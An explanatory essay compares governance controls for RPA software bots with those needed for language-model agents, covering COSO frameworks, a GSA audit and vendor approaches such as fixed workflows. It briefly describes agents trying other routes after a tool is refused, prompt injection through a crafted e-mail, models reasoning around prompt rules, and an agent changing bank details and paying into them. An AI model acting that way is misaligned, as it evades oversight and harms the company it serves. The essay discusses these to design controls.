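# Whether governance built for deterministic software bots carries over to language-model agents

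## Software bots, language-model agents and the controls written for bots

Robotic process automation (RPA) hands repetitive office work to a program, called a software bot, that repeats a scripted sequence of steps in other applications, usually through their screens. *Balancing Business, IT, and Human Capital* (Cascais Brás, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 155 sources and interviews with practitioners. It traces the name RPA to the early 2000s and finds broad agreement that bots carry out structured, rule-based tasks, work without changes to the older systems they operate, and need controls over access and logging. Typical jobs include filling in forms and collecting data into tables. American Express Global Business Travel uses bots to handle airline ticket cancellations.

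A bot that posts entries in a ledger can do damage quickly, and over more than a decade companies, auditors and vendors have worked out rules for who may write a bot, who must test it and what records it leaves. Since 2024 many of the same organisations have turned to language-model agents. In these systems, a language model receives a goal and a set of tools and chooses its next action in a loop until it judges the task done, rather than following steps written in advance. People disagree about how far rules made for bots can govern agents. One camp would keep bot governance and add to it, another would confine agents inside fixed workflows, and a third wants checks on each action while the agent runs. Many participants in the debate sell products that the answer could affect. UiPath, a large vendor of robotic process automation (RPA), now sells agents and the software to manage them, and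 Anthropic sells the language models that drive many agents.

### How a software bot works

A company might build a bot to copy supplier invoices that managers have approved in a purchasing system into a separate accounting system, where accountants would otherwise enter them by hand. The bot takes the next approved invoice from a list, opens the accounting system, clicks "New invoice", types the supplier number, the amount and the due date into three fields, clicks "Save", marks the invoice as done and starts on the next one. A developer built this script from ready-made components, or recorded a person's clicks and tidied up the recording. If the supplier number does not exist, the bot sets the invoice aside for a person if the script has a branch for that case. Otherwise, it stops with an error.

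To click "Save", the bot has to find the button. According to UiPath's *About Selectors*, screen position is unreliable for this, so the company's development tool stores a selector instead, a short fragment of XML (a markup language) that lists the attributes of the button and of everything that contains it. The entries run from the application's top window to the button. For the invoice bot, they might start with the accounting system's main window, pass through the invoice form and end with a button named "Save". Every attribute needs a constant value. If the accounting system gives the button a new identifier each time it starts, the selector no longer matches and the bot cannot find the button.

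Small redesigns can break software bots. UiPath lists minor layout or theme updates and label changes among the usual causes of failed automations. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), an experiment that compared bots with agents in healthcare, notes that periodic changes to web pages force teams to reconfigure their bots often. UiPath now offers a partial remedy, the semantic selector, which uses AI to identify a button by its purpose, so the bot can still find it after it moves or gets a new label. The bot still follows its steps in a fixed order. UiPath advises against using semantic selectors as the main method when a team needs fixed structural paths to verify its tests.

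The bot takes its invoices from a queue. UiPath's *About Queues and Transactions* gives a similar example, in which one process collects invoice data and puts it in a queue, and another takes the data out to pay the invoices in a different application. People set the rules for the queue before the first invoice arrives. Items with a deadline come first, in order of priority, and the rest follow. An administrator can require every item to have a unique reference, so that adding the same invoice twice fails. The administrator can also upload a template for the data, and an invoice that does not fit it is recorded as a failure that a reviewer can pick up.

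An orchestrator is the central software that manages the bots. UiPath sells one called Orchestrator. It delivers the correct version of each script to each bot, starts runs on demand, on a schedule or on another trigger, distributes the work and stores the logs. Some bots are attended, which means they run alongside a person at a desk. The invoice bot is unattended. The orchestrator might start it at six every evening, and in the morning an accountant can look up which version ran, which invoices it processed and where it failed.

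### How an agent works

Now suppose the same company sets up an agent and tells it to get approved invoices paid on time, without listing any steps.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how agents that run on its Claude models pursue a goal. The model receives the goal, along with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the history so far. It replies with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both. Ordinary software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to decide what to do next. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, which ends the run. In Anthropic's example, the goal is to fix failing tests in a program. The model runs the tests, finds three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. The developer had not specified the order of these steps. A developer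 can cap the number of cycles or the money spent, but neither is limited by default.

The invoice agent might have tools for reading the queue of approved invoices, operating the accounting system, searching company e-mail and sending messages. On Monday it finds two invoices, enters both and schedules the payments, much as the bot would have. On Tuesday an invoice is due the next day and the supplier's bank details are missing. The agent could search old e-mails for an account number, write to the supplier, ask someone in accounts or look at the supplier's website. All four serve the goal, and the instruction does not rank them. One of them may turn up a forged letter with a fraudster's account number. The bot would have stopped at the empty field or followed whatever branch its developer had written, rather than looking for the details.

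Bots and language-model agents also respond differently to blocked actions. UiPath lets an organisation list forbidden applications and web addresses and enforce the list while bots run. A bot that breaks the rule triggers an error and stops. In Anthropic's system, the developer decides which tool calls to allow, but a refusal does not end the run. The model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. If the invoice agent is refused access to the supplier's website, it might turn to e-mail instead.

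Bots and agents are at opposite ends of a range. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), which reports on a comparison of ten agent platforms at a global bank, orders systems by how much of the "what" and the "how" of a task remains open until run time. Between the two ends are what Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls workflows, in which language models do some of the work but code written beforehand fixes the order of the steps. Most of the enterprise deployments that Ali and colleagues observed were workflows. Vendors call business processes that combine agents, bots and people "agentic automation", and the orchestrator in such a process often runs both agents and bots.

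### Non-deterministic and goal-driven

UiPath's *About agents* describes robots as deterministic and rule-based, and agents as probabilistic and adaptive systems that operate on goals. This common description combines two properties that can occur separately and that can undermine different controls.

An automation is non-deterministic if it can give different results, or take different steps, on the same input. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a deterministic step as

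$$s_{k+1} = f_k(s_k, x_k)$$

where the same state $s_k$ and the same input $x_k$ should always produce the same next state $s_{k+1}$. Language models in ordinary commercial use do not guarantee this, even under settings that ought to. The best known of these settings is temperature, which governs how much chance enters into the choice of each next word. At temperature zero the model should always take the likeliest word. Results can still differ, because of small numerical effects in the computation and because the provider groups incoming requests into batches whose make-up keeps changing.

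An automation is goal-driven if it receives a goal and chooses how to achieve it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) calls this underspecification and treats it as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the better it can achieve a goal without a concrete specification of how to do so.

Engineers can remove an agent's randomness without removing its goal. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) presents Nightjar, a system that joins natural-language instructions to ordinary program code. Its evaluation includes runs at temperature zero on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which were still not deterministic because GPT-4.1 is a closed model. An open model on one's own machines, with the other sources of variation controlled, would allow exact repetition, and so would a store of saved replies. If the invoice agent ran on such a set-up, anyone who replayed Tuesday with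 the same data would get the same steps. Nobody would have chosen those steps beforehand, though, and a differently worded e-mail on Wednesday could lead to different ones. The combination of a goal and strict repeatability is not new. As *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out, planning programs also pursue objectives, and one that finds the cheapest delivery route can return the same route every time for the same orders.

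If the developer of an invoice bot adds one step in which a language model reads the total from a scanned invoice, the model may read a smudged figure differently on two occasions. But the order of steps stays the same, and a reviewer can still read it from top to bottom.

Randomness makes it harder for an auditor to replay a run. Goal-driven behaviour undermines any control that needs a list of steps in advance, even after a supplier has removed all randomness.

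Some variation is harmless. Mandl and colleagues propose comparing two results only on the properties that later steps of the process use. They write $\pi$ for the operation that picks out those properties, and treat two results $y$ and $y'$ as equivalent when $\pi(y) = \pi(y')$. For an invoice, $\pi$ might pick out the supplier, the amount and the payment date. Two runs that visit the accounting screens in a different order but post the same three values are equivalent. However, the test misses differences in any property that $\pi$ leaves out. If $\pi$ omits the bank account number, a payment to a fraudster counts as equivalent to a payment to the supplier.

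### The fourteen requirements for bots

The most explicit statement of bot governance comes from accounting research. In *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles*, Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024) worked with a Fortune 500 company to draw up a framework of four areas and fourteen control requirements, each something an organisation must do to keep its automation in check. They then presented the framework to 84 professionals, including internal and external auditors, chief audit executives and academics, and interviewed and surveyed them about it. The favourable feedback is evidence that practitioners find the framework useful and recognise their own organisations in it, but the study did not measure whether companies that follow it have fewer errors or frauds.

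COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private-sector body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. Many companies design their internal controls around its general framework of five components and seventeen principles. COSO commissioned *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), which fits the fourteen requirements into that framework. Two of the paper's three authors are accounting professors, and the third, Jan Gruene, leads digital internal audit in the risk advisory practice of Deloitte Germany, which advises companies on such controls. COSO has since adapted the same components and principles to generative AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026).

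The requirements in the RPA paper respond to problems that were mostly organisational. Companies reported security weaknesses, bots that multiplied without anyone in charge, and the loss of knowledge about how a process works once a bot had taken it over. Bots are cheap and easy to build and need little integration with existing systems, so staff outside the IT department ("citizen developers") can put one into service without the oversight that other software receives.

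| Area | Control requirement | COSO component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Bot usage decision | 1.1 Check whether existing software can automate the process | Risk assessment |
| | 1.2 Check whether an existing bot can perform it | Information and communication |
| | 1.3 Make sure bots comply with IT rules and standards | Control activities |
| | 1.4 Make sure developers are competent and follow policy | Control environment |
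| | 1.5 Identify the bots that matter to internal controls | Risk assessment |
| 2 Access and authorisation | 2.1 Restrict access to bot code by job responsibility | Control activities |
| | 2.2 Apply password and cybersecurity policies | Information and communication |
| 3 Process changes | 3.1 Keep an accurate inventory of unattended bots | Risk assessment |
| | 3.2 Run a formal change management process | Control activities |
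| | 3.3 Restrict who may move changes into live use | Control activities |
| 4 IT operations | 4.1 Configure and monitor the servers that run bots | Control activities |
| | 4.2 Run an incident management process | Information and communication |
| | 4.3 Monitor and log deviations from scheduled use | Monitoring activities |
| | 4.4 Document and apply backup and recovery policies | Control environment |

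### Four assumptions behind the controls

Much of this table would suit any program that runs unattended in a company. An inventory, a password policy, a backup and an incident procedure don't depend on how the program chooses its next step. Requirement 4.3 depends on this a little, since Eulerich and colleagues have in mind a monitoring system that compares runs with schedules and "expected patterns" and raises an alert when, for example, a bot overruns its allotted time. Requirements 1.2, 2.1, 3.2 and 3.3 depend on it much more, as does the COSO paper's advice on audit trails.

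Requirement 2.1 limits access to the bot's program code to people whose jobs call for it. The COSO paper lists the usual means: role-based permissions, strong authentication, and access lists on the files and folders that hold the code. These controls work because the code determines what the bot does, so anyone who controls the code controls the bot. Someone who reads the invoice bot's script learns that it copies the amount from the queue into the amount field and never touches the supplier's bank details. Under requirement 1.4, the paper also recommends periodic audits in which reviewers inspect code repositories. These audits assume that a person can read the script before it runs and know what the automation will do.

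The path assumption appears in requirement 1.2. Before a company gives an existing bot a new process, it should write test scenarios that "cover different possible paths and variations" and check whether the bot handles them accurately. For the invoice bot, a tester can do this in an afternoon by checking whether the script has a branch for an ordinary invoice, an unknown supplier, a duplicate, a missing amount and perhaps a few other cases. Testers can cover the paths only if they have a list of them, and they can get that list from the script.

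The same assumption supports the COSO paper's recommendation on audit trails, which is separate from its fourteen requirements. Under this recommendation, auditors must be able to retrace and reproduce whatever an unattended bot has done. Retracing requires a good log, while reproducing requires an automation that follows the same path when given the same input. A bot with a fixed script will normally do that as long as the applications around it have not changed. With a complete log, auditors could retrace an agent's actions but still be unable to reproduce them.

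None of the fourteen requirements mentions screens. The assumption that the organisation has approved these screens in advance comes from how bots find things. A selector identifies one element in one window of one application, so a reviewer who approves the script also approves the places where the bot will click. Vendors have added a more explicit check. UiPath has a rule that checks a bot project against an allow list of applications and web addresses, or against a list of prohibited ones. The rule can do this before anything runs because the developer has already put the file paths, selector attributes and addresses into the project. By default, the rule restricts nothing until someone fills in a list, and a violation then produces a warning. The run-time version, which stops the bot, belongs to a feature that is off by default. These defaults are tolerable for a bot whose selectors specify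 its destinations. An agent that reads screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes, a technique known as computer use, needs no selectors, and a review of its set-up would not provide such a list of destinations.

Requirements 3.2 and 3.3 govern change release, the step that moves a new version into live use. Someone who wants to alter the invoice bot submits a request stating the reason, the expected effect and the risks, and a designated team evaluates it. Testers try out the altered function, check that it still works with the other systems and document the results. After formal approval, someone other than the developer or the tester moves the new version into production, and the orchestrator delivers it to the bots. These controls rest on two assumptions, that changes arrive as new versions submitted by someone in the organisation and that a bot will handle live invoices the same way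 it did in testing. The first assumption is not quite true even for bots, because the accounting system's supplier can redesign a form without asking anyone. When that happens, the selector usually fails to match, the bot stops at the form and the error log shows the failure.

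## The view that bot governance carries over with additions

A company that already runs bots has software that starts and logs them, some record of which bots exist, and staff who have seen an unattended program go wrong. Supporters of this view argue that agents need the same things, so the company should add to what it has rather than start again.

### Forrester's case for the RPA platforms

Two analysts at Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, made early versions of this argument in 2024. On 26 April, Craig Le Clair published *Will RPA Platforms Remain Relevant?* for clients who doubted that RPA vendors could survive generative AI. He argued that they could and gave six reasons, two of which concerned governance. One was that RPA platforms "have the architecture to manage thousands of automations", which he expected to help companies manage a growing number of agents centrally.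 The other was that the platforms had "been wrestling with how to govern automations for over a decade".

His example was credentials. A bot that works through screens has to log in to the accounting system as an employee would, so someone has to store its user name and password securely. Le Clair called this new territory for generative AI start-ups and the large cloud companies. The invoice agent has to log in too, and storing its password safely is the same job whether a script or a model decides what happens next. However, the password gives access to everything the account can do, and an agent might use any of it, while a bot uses only what its script specifies.

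Le Clair was answering a commercial question. He thought the platforms' suitability for building agents mattered more than their record on governance, and he expected thousands of companies to want more from software they already had. These are reasons to expect customers to stay with RPA vendors, but they don't show that the vendors' controls work on agents.

Bernhard Schaffrik drew a more critical lesson from the same history on 20 June, in Forrester's *Automation Builders, Beware! Don’t Repeat The RPA Mistakes With Agentic Automation*. He feared "an unmanageable number of AI agents with overlapping functionalities", poorly governed and expensive to run and maintain. Companies with large numbers of bots had already met many of these problems. Some had also used bots to work around a bad process instead of fixing it. A company could repeat that mistake by having an agent write client e-mails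 that are needed only because its systems are badly connected. Schaffrik advised builders to understand the problem first, and then choose between an agent, a bot, a direct connection between systems and a better process.

Neither post offers data, but Schaffrik's warning gives some support to the view that bot governance carries over. It implies that agents will go wrong for the same organisational reasons as bots and will need some of the same remedies.

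### How well companies governed their bots

Before setting out their fourteen requirements, Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues interviewed professionals about what was going wrong with bots. *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)* identifies five problems: companies used bots as a quick fix for faulty systems, ran into control and security failures, underestimated costs, found governance complicated and lost knowledge of their own processes. Nathan Waddoups told Hurst (*Q&A*, April 2023) that one company got into trouble with its external auditors because it did not know how many bots it had. He added that almost none of the companies he and his colleagues surveyed had a framework for developing and managing RPA. A year later, Le Clair credited the platforms with over a decade of work on governance. The vendors may well have had that experience, but in 2023 many of their customers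 had not yet turned it into rules.

Rules alone did not help much either. The US General Services Administration (GSA) had a detailed policy for its bots, of which 119 were active and 24 had been retired in December 2022. The policy called for baseline monitoring, which would raise an alert if a bot read or moved more data than it should. It also called for a weekly review of the logs by the people who ran each bot, and an annual review of every bot. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), an audit by the agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that GSA never built the monitoring, never gave those people access to the logs and never carried out the annual reviews. Staff told the auditors that many of the policy's requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023 the agency published a new version that left out all three requirements.

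The auditors found similar gaps in access. GSA's rules allowed 14 days to remove access that people no longer needed, but the agency missed that limit for 55 of the 56 people who had run the retired bots. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a retired bot that handled personal data. Of 16 security plans for systems that bots used, none described the bots' access as the policy required, and seven did not mention bots. GSA agreed with the recommendations but not entirely with the finding. In April 2026, GSA OIG still listed four of the seven recommendations as open.

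These failures don't depend on how a bot chooses its next step. An agency that forgets to withdraw a retired bot's access will probably forget to do so for a retired agent, and the same procedure would fix both.

*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) describes two organisations that struggled with the cost of maintaining and supervising bots. The paper proposes a model-driven system to replace bots, which gave Wornow and colleagues a reason to choose cases in which bots disappointed. One of the organisations, a hospital, spent about 18 months on a bot for billing work. The bot handled two narrow workflows for one insurer and one department, and saved about a fifth of one full-time job. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and constant changes to insurers' websites kept breaking the bot until the hospital built a direct connection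 for it to use. The vendor supervised the bot, and managers still reviewed its output by hand.

The other organisation, a large company that sells to businesses, automated one invoice process. After a year of development, five people working with the bot did the work that had taken 20. The bot was right 60% of the time at launch and 95% six months later, after further work. A wrongly processed invoice could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so two full-time employees monitored the bot and inspected its output, and an outside firm reviewed batches by hand. Both organisations declined to extend RPA to other work.

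In both cases people checked the results, which none of the fourteen requirements explicitly calls for. People can check an invoice processed by an agent in the same way. This checking is expensive, but using an agent to remove the cost leaves open who would do the checking instead.

Companies may lose more process knowledge with agents than with bots. Mirispelakotuwa's *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss* reports on doctoral research that began with interviews with seven RPA experts and a case study of a clothing manufacturer. The research found that companies keep some knowledge of a process when bots take it over. It distinguishes knowledge of the order of activities, knowledge of the surrounding circumstances and practical experience. A bot's script at least records the order. Nobody writes such a record for an agent, so if a company replaces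 its accounts staff with an agent and the agent fails, the company could be left with only a goal and logs.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

The fullest official statement of this view is the guidance that COSO released on 23 February 2026. Two of its five authors, Marc Eulerich and David Wood, also wrote the RPA paper. The others are Scott Emett, an accounting academic, Jason Guthrie of the audit firm Ernst & Young and Jason Pikoos of Meta. The group keeps COSO's five components and seventeen principles and rejects a separate framework for generative AI. In their view, generative AI does not change the foundation, but "it changes the terrain on which the foundation is built". Wood argues that established principles let organisations build systems that are "both adaptable and audit ready" (COSO press release, quoted in Lamb, 2026, *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance*).

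COSO does not count RPA as AI and refers readers who use bots to the earlier paper. It also does not repeat the usual IT controls, although it says they remain necessary. A company that runs a bot and an agent in one process therefore has to work from both documents.

The guidance sorts uses of generative AI into eight types by what the system does. Agents come under "workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution", in which they carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. COSO's example is an agent that pulls accounting data, runs reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks, escalates exceptions and assembles the result for a reviewer. The table compares COSO's suggestions for this type with the RPA paper's main requirements for bots.

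| COSO component | For bots (2024) | For agents that run workflows (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Competent developers, a backup policy | A steward for each workflow, approval rules for changes that the agent makes to the flow |
| Risk assessment | An inventory, a list of bots that matter to internal controls | Tests of routing in unusual cases, a search for conflicts of duty that the agent's decisions create |
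| Control activities | Restricted access to code, formal change management, separate release | Simulation of routing changes before release, approval by several people, reasons for routing shown to users |
| Information and communication | An incident process, password rules | Notice of routing changes, a channel for disputes |
| Monitoring activities | Logs of departures from the schedule | Audits of routing outcomes, trends in overrides and escalations |

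Most of the right-hand column concerns routing, meaning who receives which piece of work. In COSO's illustration, an internal audit department uses generative AI to send files to reviewers with the right expertise. A wrong tag sends one project to a junior employee, and the steward adds a rule that high-risk files need another check before they move on. These precautions are sensible for a system that distributes work, but they help less with the invoice agent, whose risks lie in what it does between receiving an invoice and paying it. This part of the guidance doesn't limit the tools an agent may use. COSO does mention excessive agency and authorisation risks, but under fraud, where it asks companies to check whether their existing controls would catch them.

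COSO's advice on automated transactions fits the invoice agent better. Under it, an agent that reconciles accounts may post an entry by itself only when its confidence in a match exceeds a threshold the company has validated and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to decide. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people and a sample check afterwards. The people who set the threshold do not review the results, and staff periodically redo some reconciliations by hand.

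Much of COSO's guidance would be familiar to a bot team, including the inventory, restricted access, training, documented approvals and separation of duties. The biggest addition is that COSO counts prompts, thresholds and the connections through which a model retrieves data as part of the system. It wants companies to treat these as controlled settings, with a version history and a way to restore earlier versions. It also wants companies to search regularly for AI tools that staff have adopted without permission and, where the impact is significant, to record the model version and settings in use. Above all, it wants people to treat a model's output as a claim that needs validation, with more human checking where more is at stake.

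### Sorting the fourteen requirements

The requirements for bots are specific enough to test one by one, by asking whether a team could apply the procedures in the RPA paper to an agent and still get the protection they gave with bots. Seven requirements apply much as they stand, five must be applied to something different, and the basis for two no longer holds.

The inventory (3.1) is the easiest control to keep. Eulerich and colleagues recommend a central register of each bot's purpose, location, version and assigned responsibilities, which staff regularly compare with what is running. An agent's entry needs a few more fields, such as the data sources and model listed in COSO's sample entry for an invoice tool. COSO's guidance also replaces assigned responsibilities with a named owner, who must have the authority to make changes and be accountable for the results.

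Incident management (4.2) also applies unchanged. People still report a failure, rate its severity, escalate it and look for the cause, although the possible causes now include badly written prompts and changes by the model's supplier. Rules for passwords (2.2) protect an account regardless of what uses it. Standards for servers (4.1) and backups (4.4) apply to whatever the company runs itself. If it rents a model, it can restore its own instructions after a failure, but it has no copy of the model and cannot inspect the supplier's machines. The check for existing software that could do the job (1.1) matters more than it did for bots because, according to COSO, older kinds of automation are sometimes more reliable and less risky than generative AI.

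Separation of duties (3.3) also carries over, but it has to cover the agent's own permissions as well as the people who write, test and release its instructions. The invoice bot cannot change a supplier's bank details because its script has no such step. An agent with access to both supplier records and payments could change an account number and then pay into it, which most companies would not let one employee do.

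Five requirements still make sense once they cover something different:

- **Access to code (2.1)** becomes access to prompts, tool settings and data connections. The protection shrinks, because an agent also responds to what it reads. Someone with no access to any file can try to steer it with a carefully worded e-mail, an attack known as prompt injection.
- **Compliance with IT rules (1.3)** extends to the model's supplier. An agent that reads invoices and e-mails passes their contents to the model, so privacy rules apply there as well.
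- **Developer competence (1.4)** now includes writing secure instructions, and COSO would also train managers to interpret measures of a model's performance. The code inspections that the RPA paper recommends here are harder to transfer, since an agent's instructions do not list its steps.
- **Bots that matter to internal controls (1.5)** can no longer be found by reading scripts. A company has to look at what an agent's permissions would allow. COSO adds a test for financial reporting, which is whether management relies on the AI's output as evidence that a control works.
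- **Departures from scheduled use (4.3)** mean less when run times vary for good reasons. The invoice agent may take much longer over a missing account number than over a routine payment. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026) suggests watching the number and size of transactions and how often people override the system.

The requirement to check whether an existing bot can do a new job (1.2) is harder to meet with agents. The RPA paper's procedure starts by comparing the inputs of the process with those the bot needs. A bot with fixed input fields fails this check if the data does not fit, but an agent accepts almost any input, so the company learns very little when an agent passes. The path tests that come next need a script, which an agent does not have. The company should still ask whether it already has a suitable agent, if only to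 avoid the overlap that Schaffrik warned about.

Formal change management (3.2) becomes less reliable for agents for a different reason. A team can easily require a change request for a new prompt, but a supplier can update a hosted model without one. The procedure's last safeguard is a test before release, which for an agent gives a score on a set of cases rather than assurance about every similar case.

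### When the wording survives and the procedure does not

The count of twelve out of fourteen is weaker evidence for continuity than it seems, because the requirements do different jobs. An inventory establishes that an agent exists and who answers for it. Incident management helps after something has gone wrong. Companies could predict what a bot would do mainly because they tested its paths, controlled its code and tested each change. These are the protections that fail or weaken with agents.

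The survival of COSO's seventeen principles is even weaker evidence. One of them, that an organisation selects and develops general controls over technology, would apply to any technology. COSO itself says that its components do not prescribe a particular technology. This generality explains why the principles have lasted, but it also means a company can learn little from their survival about whether its existing checks still work.

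The principle of keeping good information and traceable records applies to both bots and agents, but the procedure differs. The RPA paper recommends that auditors be able to reproduce a bot's work. The 2026 guidance recommends that companies keep prompts, inputs, outputs and model versions so that people can assess "output similarity", which means an agent's auditor has to decide whether a result is similar enough.

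Change control shifts in a similar way, from approval before a change to detection afterwards. COSO wants companies to reassess the risk of a significant change, including a supplier's, before it affects operations. In one of its own illustrations, a legal team uses generative AI to find clauses in contracts, and an update by the supplier of the text-recognition software makes the results worse. The team notices this in its quarterly monitoring and goes back to the old version within 24 hours. But the update was already live by then, and quarterly checks could allow weeks of bad results before anyone notices.

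The meaning of a failed control changes as well. COSO suggests that the definition "may need to evolve", with error tolerances on several measures instead of a simple pass or fail. If an agent handles 20,000 invoices a month and gets one in a thousand wrong, someone has to decide whether those 20 errors are a control failure or normal operation. The RPA paper gives no guidance on that. Deloitte, which sells audit and advisory services, supports COSO's approach but still describes "a fundamental shift in mindset", from assurance at one point in time to continuous monitoring.

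Defenders of continuity reasonably reply that frameworks like COSO's exist so that procedures can change without renegotiating who is responsible for what. Bots forced companies to write new procedures under old principles, and the results were useful. Auditors and managers already share the vocabulary, and a company that discarded it would probably spend a year rebuilding its inventory and approval rules under new names. This is a strong argument for keeping the framework, but it gives no reason to keep old procedures that relied on the bot following a script.

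The risk is that companies treat bots and agents as the same thing. The RPA paper ends with checklists, and one question is whether the company has a formal change management process for bots, with approvals, testing and documentation. A company that replaces its invoice bot with an agent and keeps its old forms could truthfully answer yes. GSA's policy also included weekly log reviews when the people responsible for them could not open the logs.

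## The view that agents should work inside fixed workflows

Most vendors of software bots propose to keep the bots and add language models beside them. A model reads a document or chooses between options, and a deterministic automation then acts on the result. Companies can test and approve the part that types into the accounting system much as they did before. The vendors also benefit, because customers who adopt this arrangement keep buying bots.

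### UiPath's controlled agency

UiPath calls its version "controlled agency". Its *Agentic automation* describes a trade-off: more freedom to act usually makes results less predictable. Agents have more freedom than bots but are less reliable, so UiPath has agents use bots as tools to get some of both qualities. In its example, an agent compares flights and hotels for a business trip, then calls a bot to enter the passenger's name and payment details.

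UiPath's *Scaling agentic AI starts with controlled agency*, written by one of the company's product marketing managers, gives a fuller account. Under controlled agency, an agent acts freely within limits that administrators and developers set and the platform enforces. These limits cover the data, actions and systems available to the agent and the logging of what it does. UiPath contrasts them with instructions in a prompt, which "models can reason around". For example, the model may try to change a supplier's bank details even if the invoice agent's prompt forbids it, but the attempt fails if none of the agent's tools can make that change.

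UiPath describes two layers of control. The inner layer is the agent loop, where controls restrict what the agent can do in each cycle. The outer layer is the business process around the agent, which also includes bots, people and other software.

For the invoice process, the outer workflow might take the next approved invoice from the queue and check that no field is empty. A complete invoice goes straight to the bot without a model running. An invoice with missing bank details goes to an agent that can read the supplier's record, search company e-mail and draft a message, but never logs in to the accounting system. The agent reports what it found, someone in accounts confirms it, and the bot enters the payment.

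The tools can be narrow. On UiPath's platform, an agent can call an API workflow, an automation that connects to other software directly rather than through its screens. The workflow exposes only the operations and data its developer built it to handle. A bot can limit access in the same way for an application that people use through screens. An agent whose only tool is "schedule payment" can do nothing else in the accounting system. The bot behind the tool holds the password, which removes much of the credential problem that Forrester's Le Clair raised.

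UiPath says that limiting the available actions avoids "hallucinations and errors", but it gives no error rates. A narrow tool prevents an agent from carrying out an operation that nobody intended to offer, but it does much less to prevent wrong information from being passed to one that the company offers.

### Who fixes the order of steps

A process can contain a language model and still follow a fixed path. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) allows the path to branch as long as no model composes it during the run. One practical way to tell a workflow from an agent loop is that the design fixes the number of model calls in a workflow, while the model determines it in a loop.

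A model can influence the path of a workflow without controlling it. For example, a model might sort suppliers' e-mails into queries, complaints and notices of new bank details, each with its own route in the workflow. The model may put an e-mail in the wrong group, but a reviewer can list all three routes and test them.

Microsoft offers both arrangements in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Microsoft's *Flows overview* describes agent flows as rule-based automations in which the same input always produces the same output. Microsoft's *Introducing agent flows* gives the example of an audit procedure in which an agent passes the context to a flow, which collects the required documents, summarises them and obtains approvals from people. If a language model writes the summaries, the flow is more likely to repeat the same steps than the same wording.

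Builders can add such a flow to an agent as a tool and write instructions on when to use it. According to Microsoft, the agent's planning component, or orchestrator, then selects the right flow when needed. Builders can also put an agent inside a flow. Collab365's *Copilot Studio workflows can hand judgement to an agent* describes a feature, in public preview in August 2026, in which a workflow sends a message and earlier data to an agent, waits for the reply and passes it to later steps.

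The choice between them matters a great deal to an auditor. When the agent sits inside the workflow, a developer can place an approval step after its answer, and every case will go through it. When the workflow is one of the agent's tools, an approval step inside it runs only if the agent calls the workflow. Telling the agent to call the workflow every time is the kind of prompt-level rule that UiPath warns about.

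### Other vendors' versions

SS&C (2026), which owns the RPA vendor Blue Prism, launched an agent platform called WorkHQ on 29 April. It lets customers introduce agents where they add value "while retaining deterministic automation where control is essential". SS&C says it runs more than 4,000 digital workers, its term for software bots, and more than 50 agents in its own business. By count, agents were a small part of the company's automation, but the figures don't measure how much work each kind does.

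In February, AI News' *SS&C Blue Prism on the journey from RPA to agentic automation* (2026) quoted Brian Halpin, SS&C Blue Prism's managing director for automation, on why the company was moving cautiously. Halpin expects the market to end up with agents that receive only an outcome, such as "I want this loan reviewed". He does not think the market is ready, and cites trust, regulation, auditability, security, invented answers and responses that change when the underlying model does. In this view, fixed workflows are a stage on the way to more autonomy. Better models could remove some of his reasons for caution, but an auditor who needs to know the steps beforehand would still object.

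Automation Anywhere, another large RPA vendor, presents the mixture as the permanent answer: "Probabilistic-only agents hallucinate. Deterministic-only agents stall." Its senior vice president Dustin Snell says most agent projects fail because they are "either too autonomous or too constrained", according to PEX Network's *Automation Anywhere & OpenAI launch new generation of AI-native agentic solutions*. This is hard to test, since almost any failed project could fit one of those descriptions. Automation Anywhere (2026), a document for UK public-sector buyers, describes combining a model's reasoning with deterministic bot and API steps, and reports over a million agent executions across more than 1,500 live projects. Those figures show that customers use the product, but not how often it fails.

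Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, gives a more specific reason for using fixed workflows. In its earlier agents, the model directed every decision. The agents kept no record of which mandatory steps a user had completed, so they sometimes returned to finished ones, and they were more likely to lose context in longer processes. The version on general release since February 2026 separates deterministic execution from the model's reasoning. Salesforce described these faults while promoting the replacement, but its account of problems in its own product is still more informative than a general call for balance.

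### How narrowly companies confine their agents

The best evidence of how teams build agents comes from outside the RPA industry. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use, and on a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom reported on such systems. In 16 of the 20 case studies, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The agent works autonomously within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks.

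The survey's findings are consistent with this view. About 68% of the deployed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One team gave its fault-investigating agent read-only access, so it writes reports for engineers but cannot change anything. Another gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it.

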